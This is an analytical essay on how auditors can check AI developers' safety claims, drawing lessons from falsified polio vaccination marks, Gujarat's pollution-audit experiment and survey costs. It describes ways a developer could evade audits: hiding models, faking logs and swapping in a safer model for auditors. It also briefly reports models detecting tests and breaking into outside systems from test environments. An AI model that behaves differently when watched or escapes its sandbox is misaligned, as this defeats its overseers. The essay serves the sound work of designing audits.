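The Independent Monitoring Board's *Twenty-Third Report* (2024) puts much of the blame on fear. Vaccinators and their supervisors were under intense pressure to finish the job and "terrified of transmitting bad news up the line". The results included false marks, false data and hidden children. According to Arab News' *The world nearly beat polio* (2025), one vaccinator told the Associated Press that some managers had instructed workers to mark children falsely. Health workers also told RFE/RL that parents opposed to vaccination had got hold of the markers and used them on their own children, so a false mark doesn't show who put it there.

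None of these accounts establishes how common false marks are. The Express Tribune's *Fake marking derailing K-P's anti-polio campaign* comes closest. It describes blood samples from 13 children with polio in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and neighbouring districts, seven of whom had not been vaccinated, and attributes this to false marks. But the advisory group counted only 12 polio cases in all of Pakistan in 2018, the year the samples went to the laboratory, so the newspaper's figures may be wrong.

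### Why a random sample doesn't help

Suppose that vaccinators reach 80% of the children in an area and falsely mark some of the rest. If *c* is true coverage and *f* is the share of unvaccinated children with a false mark, surveyors will find marks on this share of children:

*c* + *f*(1 − *c*)

Under the polio rule, which allows at most three unmarked children in 60, false marks greatly improve the chances of an area with 80% true coverage:

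| Unvaccinated children with a false mark | Children with a mark | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 14% |
| 75% | 95% | 65% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% |

Even a perfect random sample of households can give surveyors the wrong answer, because the vaccinators make the marks that the surveyors count and can mark children without vaccinating them. A larger sample would only measure the share of marked children more precisely. An auditor who randomly samples an AI developer's test logs has the same problem if the developer's staff wrote false entries in them.

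A back-check can expose false marks only if the second team looks for something other than the mark. In the example where 95% of children have a mark, 15 of every 95 marks are false. If surveyors asked the families of 18 randomly chosen marked children whether a vaccinator had given the drops, they would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one family whose child was missed. But parents who had marked their own children would probably lie. Pakistani surveyors also ask market traders and the local prayer leader about the vaccinators' work, according to Dawn's *Anomaly detected in polio vaccination data*.

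Blood tests are harder to fake, because falsely marking a child as vaccinated doesn't produce antibodies. The Independent Monitoring Board cites a blood survey from about 2022 in which only 60% of those tested in the districts of Killa Abdullah and Chaman had protection against the remaining type of wild poliovirus, despite repeated campaigns. False marks may not be the cause of the low figure, because insecurity and migration also kept vaccinators from reaching children there.

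*Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Mbaeyi, ul Haq and colleagues, 2024) reports that the finger-mark surveys found problems in Killa Abdullah, where only 37.5% of union councils, the smallest administrative areas, passed in June 2024. Provincial pass rates were much higher, at 82% to 89%. Meanwhile, the share of Pakistan's sewage samples containing wild poliovirus rose from 5% in 2023 to 22% in the first half of 2024. Sewage testing can warn of spread without relying on vaccinators, but it can't show which children they missed or whether anyone lied. The injected polio vaccine also makes it harder to compare sewage results with survey results, because it protects children from paralysis without stopping them from spreading the virus.

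In an audit of an AI developer, the equivalent of a blood test is to rerun the safety test instead of reading the log. This works if the model still exists in the same form, but it can't show whether staff were watching a monitoring system on a particular night in the past.

### Preparing for the visit

A clinic that knows when the auditors are coming can fill in its missing tally sheets the week before. An AI developer with the same notice could write up tests it had left undocumented, close old incident tickets or put extra staff on monitoring until the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing of assessments that use confidential information.

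Some preparation is useful, since a developer may fix real faults before an audit and keep them fixed. But if it returns to its old practices afterwards, the audit's findings apply only to the weeks around the visit.

The obvious countermeasure is to arrive unannounced, but one visit reveals little about the rest of the year. Suppose a developer fails to monitor its internal models properly in five weeks out of 52. An auditor who visits in a random week has about a 10% chance of catching a lapse. Checking the records of 23 randomly chosen weeks instead would raise that chance to 95%.

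For that to work, the developer must be unable to rewrite the records once it knows which weeks the auditor has drawn. One solution is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file:

1. Each night, the developer calculates the hash of that day's log and sends it to an outsider. The log itself stays secret.
2. Months later, the auditor draws some dates at random, and the developer hands over the logs for those dates.
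3. The auditor recalculates the hashes. If anyone has changed even one character of a log, its hash will no longer match.

A matching hash proves that the log has not changed since it was hashed, but not that it was true or complete. If vaccinators had photographed every marked finger and sent in the hashes that evening, the false marks would still have passed the check.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They recommend combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

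### Leaving cases off the list

A survey that uses a vaccination team's household list will miss a child who was hidden from the team. Similarly, an AI developer could leave an internal model off the list it gives the auditor.

To find missing cases, the auditor can build a second list from records that other people keep for other purposes, such as bills from cloud computing companies. Comparing the two lists also gives an estimate of how many cases are on neither. Suppose the developer lists 25 internal models, and the auditor finds 20 models in the billing records, 16 of which are on the developer's list. The developer has therefore listed about 16/20, or 80%, of its models, and the total is probably about:

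25 / 0.8 ≈ 31

The two lists together contain 29 models, so about two more are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a model's chance of being on the other. Someone who deliberately conceals a model will try to keep it off both, in which case the estimate is too low.

Polio officials have used a similar comparison. Internal World Health Organization reviews found workers recording more used vaccine vials than they had received, according to Arab News. The false reports were exposed because someone else kept the supply record. But vaccinators can make the numbers match by throwing vaccine away. The Pakistani prime minister's adviser on polio, Babar bin Atta, said he had reports of teams doing this and then marking unvaccinated children as vaccinated, according to Dawn. A developer could likewise record a hidden model's computing time under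 a listed project. The total would match, so the auditor would have to examine what individual jobs had computed.

Cases can also drop out after the draw. In Pakistan, surveyors sometimes skip many of the sampled households. *Report of the Eighteenth Meeting of the Technical Advisory Group* (Technical Advisory Group on Polio Eradication, 2025) recommends setting a limit on non-response, above which an area automatically fails. It also calls for research into whether these families are avoiding the vaccine, tired of opening the door or not at home. An auditor could set a similar limit for records that a developer can't produce. A strict limit would sometimes penalise a developer that lost data innocently, but without a limit, a developer would be safer losing a bad record than handing it over.

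### Changing what counts

In a 2016 polio campaign in the Pakistani province of Sindh, measured coverage depended on the definition of "vaccinated". *Fractional-Dose Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine Campaign* reports that surveyors checked 2,100 children and found coverage of 82% based on finger marks and 90% based on parents' memory. About one child in eleven had no mark even though the parents said the child had been vaccinated. Some parents may have been mistaken, or vaccinators may have forgotten to mark some children.

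With a 90% target, the campaign would have passed under one definition and failed under the other. The survey's organisers published both figures, but a less scrupulous programme could have waited for the results and reported only the better one.

AI developers can pass a check without keeping the commitment more easily because they write many of the definitions themselves. If a safety framework requires new tests for each new model, a developer can avoid them by calling the model an update. The distinction between a new model and an update also mattered in the dispute over Google's Deep Think.

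To prevent this, the rule has to specify in advance what triggers a new test, preferably something measurable. Suppose tests are due whenever a model scores at least 10 points higher than the previous release on an agreed ability measure. A developer could release three updates, each 8 points better than the last, and gain 24 points without running them. The rule would be harder to avoid if the gain were measured from the last *tested* version, since the second update, at 16 points, would then trigger new tests.

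Even a good numerical rule can miss a new kind of danger. Somebody then has to judge whether a test is needed, and an outsider has less reason than the developer to decide that it isn't. Whoever decides should record the decision before the release, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the results.

### Narrowing the scope

A developer can also pass by having the auditor check only releases that complied. In the earlier example, four of a company's 40 releases had each skipped a required test. If all four were minor updates and the company hired an auditor to check only its ten most prominent models, the auditor would correctly find 100% compliance, while the rate for all 40 releases would be 90%. Nobody would have lied, but customers who read only "independent audit finds full compliance" would be misled.

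An audit's scope can also shrink without anyone choosing it. In the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, 26 union councils were completely closed to vaccination teams in June 2025, according to the Technical Advisory Group on Polio Eradication. They contained about 95,000 children, or 9% of the programme's target there. Suppose vaccinators reached 95% of the children in the rest of the south and none in the closed areas. Overall coverage would be about 86%, but surveyors who could visit only the open areas would report 95%.

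Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find a problem, and to set their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's. If confidentiality prevents a wider audit, the auditor can still report the scope alongside the result as a fraction, such as "10 of 40 releases".

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports. All of them included some information about what the evaluators had examined, but only five covered it thoroughly. The researchers warn that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead if reported selectively.

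### Showing the auditor a different model

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Every laboratory measurement could be accurate and still be a poor guide to the cars' emissions in normal use.

An AI developer could pass an audit without keeping its commitment by giving the auditor a safer model than the one it sells, or by recognising the auditor's account and applying stricter filters to it. It could also show the auditor the real model and replace it the following week. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

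Researchers have developed ways to detect a swapped model from its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, studied companies that sell access to Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could get answers from the original models. They sent the same prompts to an original and to a company's service, collected several answers from each, and measured how similar the answers were. If the service runs the original model, its answers should resemble the original's answers about as closely as the original's answers resemble each other.

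With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's original models, so their customers were getting something different from what Meta had released. The services may not have cheated, since companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and a software error can also change the answers. None of the services was deceiving a safety auditor.

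A provider that expects the test can make a model swap harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) tested several detection methods against subtler swaps, including sending only some requests to the substitute model. Methods based on the text of the answers often worked poorly. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word worked better, but many providers don't reveal these probabilities.

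Substituting a different model for only some customer requests is hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the audited model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests and the substitute refuses 75%. If every customer gets the substitute, an auditor who sends about 50 requests to the audited model and 50 to the public service has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If only one customer request in ten goes to the substitute, the public service refuses 93% overall, and the auditor needs to send about 2,200 requests to each for the same chance of detection.

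A company could preserve the answers its model gave an auditor and change the rest, and choosing the questions cleverly may not help. Godinot and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a company that can alter its model after answering an auditor, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling for estimating properties such as whether it treats two groups equally. Large modern models are very flexible, so this is an argument for choosing questions at random.

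Auditors can make a swap harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to them, and by repeating the tests after the audit ends. They can also take a hash of the model's weights and later check that the developer's servers are using the same file. Special hardware could prove this without revealing the weights, but the developer would have to install it on the machines that serve customers. The filters or instructions could still differ even if the weights match, so the auditor would need to check those too.

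### Listening to staff

Employees may know about a hidden model or a false log that no sample would reveal. Pakistani and Afghan polio vaccination workers warned senior managers of serious problems as early as 2017, according to internal documents described by Arab News. Insiders said the problems went unaddressed for years. The World Health Organization's polio director, Jamal Ahmed, replied that the programme had "robust monitoring and evaluation processes". OpenAI employees also warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

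Reports like these are more useful if staff can make them directly to the auditor, without going through the managers they are complaining about. If only five people know about a model, the company can easily guess who reported it, even if the report is confidential. Staff can also be wrong, or may have a grudge. The auditor should treat a report as a reason to examine particular records, and keep those records out of the random sample used to estimate the compliance rate. Otherwise, the estimate will overstate how common violations are.

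Protecting people who report false records won't remove the pressure to create them. According to Dawn's *Fake polio markers highlight risks to Pakistan vaccination drive*, a senior health official in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa said local authorities had hidden the true figures because they feared being blamed for children they had missed. The Express Tribune reports that the government has dismissed several vaccinators in Bannu district over false marks. But if vaccinators can also lose their jobs for admitting that they missed a child, making a false mark that surveyors will probably never detect may seem safer.

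## Who should choose and pay the auditor, and what do current rules say?

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to report what that company wants. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment that changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half the plants. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit.

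### How plants hired their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires a private audit firm and pays it directly. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed members with specified science and engineering degrees, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. If the regulator found a report inaccurate, it could revoke the auditor's certificate and void the auditor's other reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

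In practice, auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200–300. Plants in the study paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

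### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. The researchers kept 240 plants in the ordinary system and moved 233 to a new one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
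2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

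Dropping from the top group to the bottom therefore cost an auditor a third of its fee on every audit. But the score averaged the differences between the two sets of readings, so an auditor that reported some pollutants too high and others too low could still score well.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system. Auditors there had not been told this could happen, so the researchers could compare honesty under the two systems.

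### Fewer false reports, and less pollution

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. Most of their readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Measure | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
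| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

In the ordinary system, 59% of the back-check readings were over the particulate limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. If the auditors' readings had been honest, and had clustered below the limit because plants spent just enough on pollution control to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

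Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters properly that day and turned them off afterwards. This could explain part of the difference between an audit and an unannounced back-check. But it can't easily explain why the difference was so much smaller under the new system, since those plants also knew the date.

Some firms worked in both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system. This means the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

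About 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, and these may have included the dirtiest. The new system didn't significantly change the number of reports, and the main results held after the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that did and didn't submit one.

Duflo and colleagues commissioned a separate survey about six months after the last audits to find out whether more honest audits reduced pollution. The survey included plants that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the result, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.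 The researchers argue that those readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 points from a base of 57%, which could easily be chance. Pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, and many of them probably remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties may explain this. It threatened closure or cut off power less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

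### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in that system got all the parts together. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Some parts would also probably fail alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could take the extra money and still invent readings. Back-checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor.

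The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports in the ordinary system stayed flat. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system after one of their clients there was back-checked, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

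### What carries over to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but they think the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. In every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The conflict is easy to imagine at an AI developer, but several of the remedies would need changes.

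Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Suppose only three firms are qualified to audit a leading AI developer. If one helped design the developer's safety controls and another earns most of its income from a competitor, only one eligible firm is left. A public body could still choose the auditor, which would prevent the developer from picking a lenient one, but random selection would no longer protect against a bad choice by that body.

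The assignments would also have to last longer, because an auditor can learn to sample wastewater at a new factory in a day but may need months to understand a developer's logs and testing software. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning about a client is expensive. A fixed term of several years, which the developer can't shorten or renew, would keep most of the benefit.

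Back-checks transfer more easily if they cover individual cases instead of whole companies. If a regulator repeated the audit of one developer in six each year, a false report would have a five-in-six chance of not being re-examined. A second team could instead re-examine a random fifth of the cases in every audit. If the first auditor approved 480 test records and ten of those approvals were wrong, a second team checking a random 96 of them would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten.

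Back-checkers need some independence from the auditors they check. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with those auditors. With only a few AI audit firms, a firm that back-checks another this year could be checked by it next year, and each would have a reason to go easy on the other. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might have started to collude in Gujarat too if the reform had lasted more than two years.

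Paying auditors by rank would make little sense with three firms, because the best of three inaccurate auditors would still come first, and the three could agree to be equally lenient. A fixed standard, such as a maximum share of cases in which the back-check reaches a different conclusion, would avoid these problems. But it requires a question that two teams can answer in the same way, such as how much of a chemical is in wastewater. Auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is "adequate", and cutting one auditor's pay for disagreeing would encourage auditors to guess each other's opinions.

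Hired auditors might be more honest in AI than they were in Gujarat, partly because a large, well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small laboratory selling $300 reports. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more when a market has only a few firms, but they cite recent American experience as evidence that reputation isn't enough without oversight. Their examples include credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies whose debt they rate.

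### The White House accord

The most prominent new promise of outside audits leaves most of these choices open. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms almost in full. Each company promises four layers of control:

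1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

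The reference to breaking into systems follows incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". That summary slightly understates the third layer, which brings in an outsider, but the company picks the outsider, who reports to the company's own board.

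The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
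| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditor does not have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined any models.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, since the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check. This could be useful if the auditors help to show which standards are too vague to test, but an auditor that helps to write the standards would later be judging its own work. The board committee may also hold its first compliance review before the auditor has found anything, and would then have to rely on the company's staff. The commitment to hold that review has the softest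 wording of all, since the companies only "will aim" to do so, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What makes an auditor independent?

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but doesn't define the word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this is a serious gap because two companies could both claim to have kept the promise, one after a thorough investigation and the other after a narrow check by a firm that had helped design its controls. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships with the company, use defined criteria, state what they left out and submit to independent quality review. She also recommends accreditation "where appropriate".

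Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so rules of this kind would probably bring it customers. The Gujarat results still support much of the criticism, but they give less support to accreditation as a remedy. Gujarat's auditors were already certified, had to hold relevant degrees and could lose their licences for false reports, but they misreported while the plants chose and paid them.

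Independent quality review is a more promising part of her proposal, provided the reviewer re-examines some of the evidence. A reviewer who only read the auditor's paperwork would have missed most of the false reports in Gujarat, because they contained plausible numbers in the right format.

Defenders of voluntary rules can point out that six competing companies promised outside audits, with dates, in about two months, while legislation often takes years. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which may be easier than amending a law when the best way to test a model keeps changing.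 They accept in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law.

Gujarat also shows that making audits compulsory doesn't ensure honest ones. The state had required audits for 13 years when the experiment began, and the regulator still couldn't use them. A voluntary audit with an assigned auditor and back-checks could be more informative than a compulsory one by an auditor the company chose.

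The voluntary approach runs into difficulty when an audit produces a bad result. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution when honest reports reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a board committee that the company appoints. A conscientious board might delay a model's release because of the findings, but outsiders might not know if it didn't. A company could face action under ordinary consumer protection law for lying to customers about the result, but probably not for keeping quiet about it.

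### State laws and federal drafts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets rules that a regulator can enforce but doesn't require an audit. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that, much as under the Seoul commitments.

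Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about whether a developer has followed its framework. The maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the stricter rules begin, although a developer might fear the publicity more. The attorney general first has to learn of the violation, and the law helps by protecting employees who report serious risks and requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But no outsider routinely compares the framework with the developer's logs. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

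New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. That office could be well suited to run a random assignment scheme, but the Act doesn't create one.

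SB 813 was one of two California bills that addressed the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused, which would have given them a good reason to accept outside scrutiny. The bill could also have recreated the problem in Gujarat, because developers could choose among the licensed certifiers and each certifier would want their business. Much would have depended on whether anyone could detect lenient certifiers without back-checks, and whether the attorney general then withdrew their licences.

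The 2025 version of the other bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct. A register could help identify auditors with a record of complaints, but it wouldn't expose a false report that satisfied both the auditor and the client, since neither would complain.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) groups independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protections, but it is a discussion draft from June and imposes no duties.

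### European rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than SB 53. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model, and to give them adequate access, information and time. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, and when the developer searches for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce.

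The developer still chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator's task is to find out how dangerous the model is, not whether the developer kept its promises. An evaluator could show that a model is fairly safe without discovering that the developer had skipped half of its own tests.

The AI Act itself provides a stronger check. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has no say in which experts the Commission chooses. But the Commission doesn't have to use these investigative powers on a regular schedule or on randomly chosen models.

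The EU's Digital Services Act, whose audits now cover ChatGPT's search function, has the most detailed rules on auditor independence. The company hires and pays the auditor. The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

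These rules remove the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a favourable report. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the client, and this is the main conflict. Gujarat's three-year limit was much stricter than the EU's ten-year limit, but it did not prevent false reports.

The table compares these arrangements with the reformed system in Gujarat:

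| | Gujarat's new system | White House accord | EU code of practice | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | A lottery | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Not specified, presumably the company | Not specified, presumably the company | The company |
| What access is guaranteed? | Three visits a year to take measurements | None specified | Adequate access to the model and information about it | Data, staff, premises and test systems |
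| Who re-checks the work? | Engineering colleges | Nobody specified | The Commission, if it chooses | The Commission, if it chooses |
| Who sees the results? | The plant and the regulator | The board committee | The Commission, with public summaries where needed | The Commission and the public, minus confidential parts |
| What can a bad result lead to? | Closure or loss of power | No legal penalty | Fines under the AI Act | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue |
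| Is random sampling required? | Yes, for back-checks | No | No | No, though samples must be representative and free of company interference |

None of the three current arrangements takes the choice of auditor away from the company or requires routine back-checks. In Gujarat, these two features were introduced together, so adopting only one might achieve much less.

### Would government inspectors be better?

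Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their next contract, and a legislature can give them powers that private auditors lack. Inspectors can also be technically capable, as the UK AI Security Institute showed with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Gujarat is a reason for caution here too, because the state's High Court introduced private audits when government inspections seemed to be failing. One regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. A government inspecting only a handful of AI developers could examine each one far more thoroughly, if it could recruit enough people with the right skills.

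Governments can also put pressure on their own inspectors. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but a government might prefer some results to others if it wants its country's AI companies to succeed or is in a dispute with one of them. A company also can't replace a government inspector the way it can replace an auditor.

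Splitting the work between several bodies would reduce both kinds of pressure. A regulator could run the lottery and collect the fees, private firms could do the audits, and a university or another country's AI institute could do the back-checks. Anyone who wanted a false result would then have to influence at least two organisations, without knowing in advance which cases the second would examine.

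## What does independent checking cost, and how much is worth buying?

A national household survey typically costs between $1 million and $2 million. Development Initiatives' *household surveys factsheet* (2017) cites a 2015 estimate for 77 of the countries that receive the most aid, in which a Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) cost $1.6 million on average and UNICEF's similar survey cost $1.0 million. The price depends partly on the number of households surveyed, which ranged from 1,947 in Samoa to about 600,000 in India.

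Recounting clinic records can be much cheaper. From 2012 to 2014, Zambia ran a pilot that paid clinics for the services they provided, and it once hired outsiders to recount a sample of the clinics' records. *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) puts the cost of the recount at 1.5% of the project's $15 million, or about $225,000. But a recount can't show how many children the clinics missed, so it isn't a substitute for a survey.

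### Would surveys have paid for themselves?

Gavi overpaid 51 countries by about $140 million, or $2.7 million each, according to the figures in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*. Gavi paid for increases in the number of vaccinated children, so checking those payments would have taken two surveys in each country, one at the start and another at the end. At $1.6 million per survey, that would have cost about $163 million, more than the overpayment. If the true overpayment was closer to Gavi's own estimate of $30–40 million, the surveys would have cost at least four times as much as they saved.

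The surveys also couldn't have confirmed or refuted claims of small changes. If each survey has a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the margin for the change between two surveys is about 7 points (5 × √2). In a country with 500,000 infants, that is 35,000 children, or $700,000 in rewards at $20 a child.

This calculation undervalues surveys in other ways. Many of the countries already had surveys, which is how the researchers could estimate the overpayment. A DHS also measures child deaths, nutrition and much else, so its whole cost shouldn't be charged to vaccination. The exaggeration was also uneven, with six countries overstating their increase fourfold, so Gavi could have saved money by commissioning extra surveys only where the reports looked suspicious.

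### What happened when one funder withdrew

The United States paid about two thirds of the cost of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), according to Development Initiatives. In January 2025, it cancelled the programme's five-year contract, worth about $237 million. Abdel Ghany (2026), a researcher at Oxford, told a UK parliamentary committee that the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys.

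Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* puts the saving at about $47 million a year, less than 0.1% of the US aid budget. Surveys were under way in 23 countries. In ten of them, interviewers had collected the data but the analysis was unfinished. Nigeria's survey was among those interrupted, and it was probably the one that found DTP3 coverage of 53% when clinics had reported 85%.

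The Gates Foundation provided $39 million to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. Spread over the 35 months of the Gates grant, the total is about $15 million a year, less than a third of what the United States had been spending on the programme. The money keeps the existing data available and pays to finish surveys in fewer than 15 countries, but it doesn't restore the programme's training or its surveys elsewhere. As of August 2026, the programme was still looking for new donors.

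The surveys were independent of the health ministries whose figures they tested, but they depended on one government's budget. Abdel Ghany concludes that relying on a single donor and a single contractor was a mistake. AI audits would face the same risk if one government or foundation paid for them all. A pool funded by compulsory fees from several developers would be harder to shut down, as long as no developer could withhold its share after a bad result.

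### The cost of checking claims for payment

Many health schemes pay clinics a bonus for each service they report, so they have to check claims continually. The cost varies enormously:

| Scheme | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi, 2011 | Outside re-checks of a sample | 1% of total spending |
| Zambia, 2012–14 | One outside recount | 1.5% of total spending |
| Argentina | Checks on provinces' claims | About 10% of the maximum bonuses |
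| Burundi, national scheme | All verification | 16% of total costs |
| Burundi, earlier pilot | All verification | 25–30% of the budget |
| Benin, 2013–14 | All verification | 50% of the bonuses paid |

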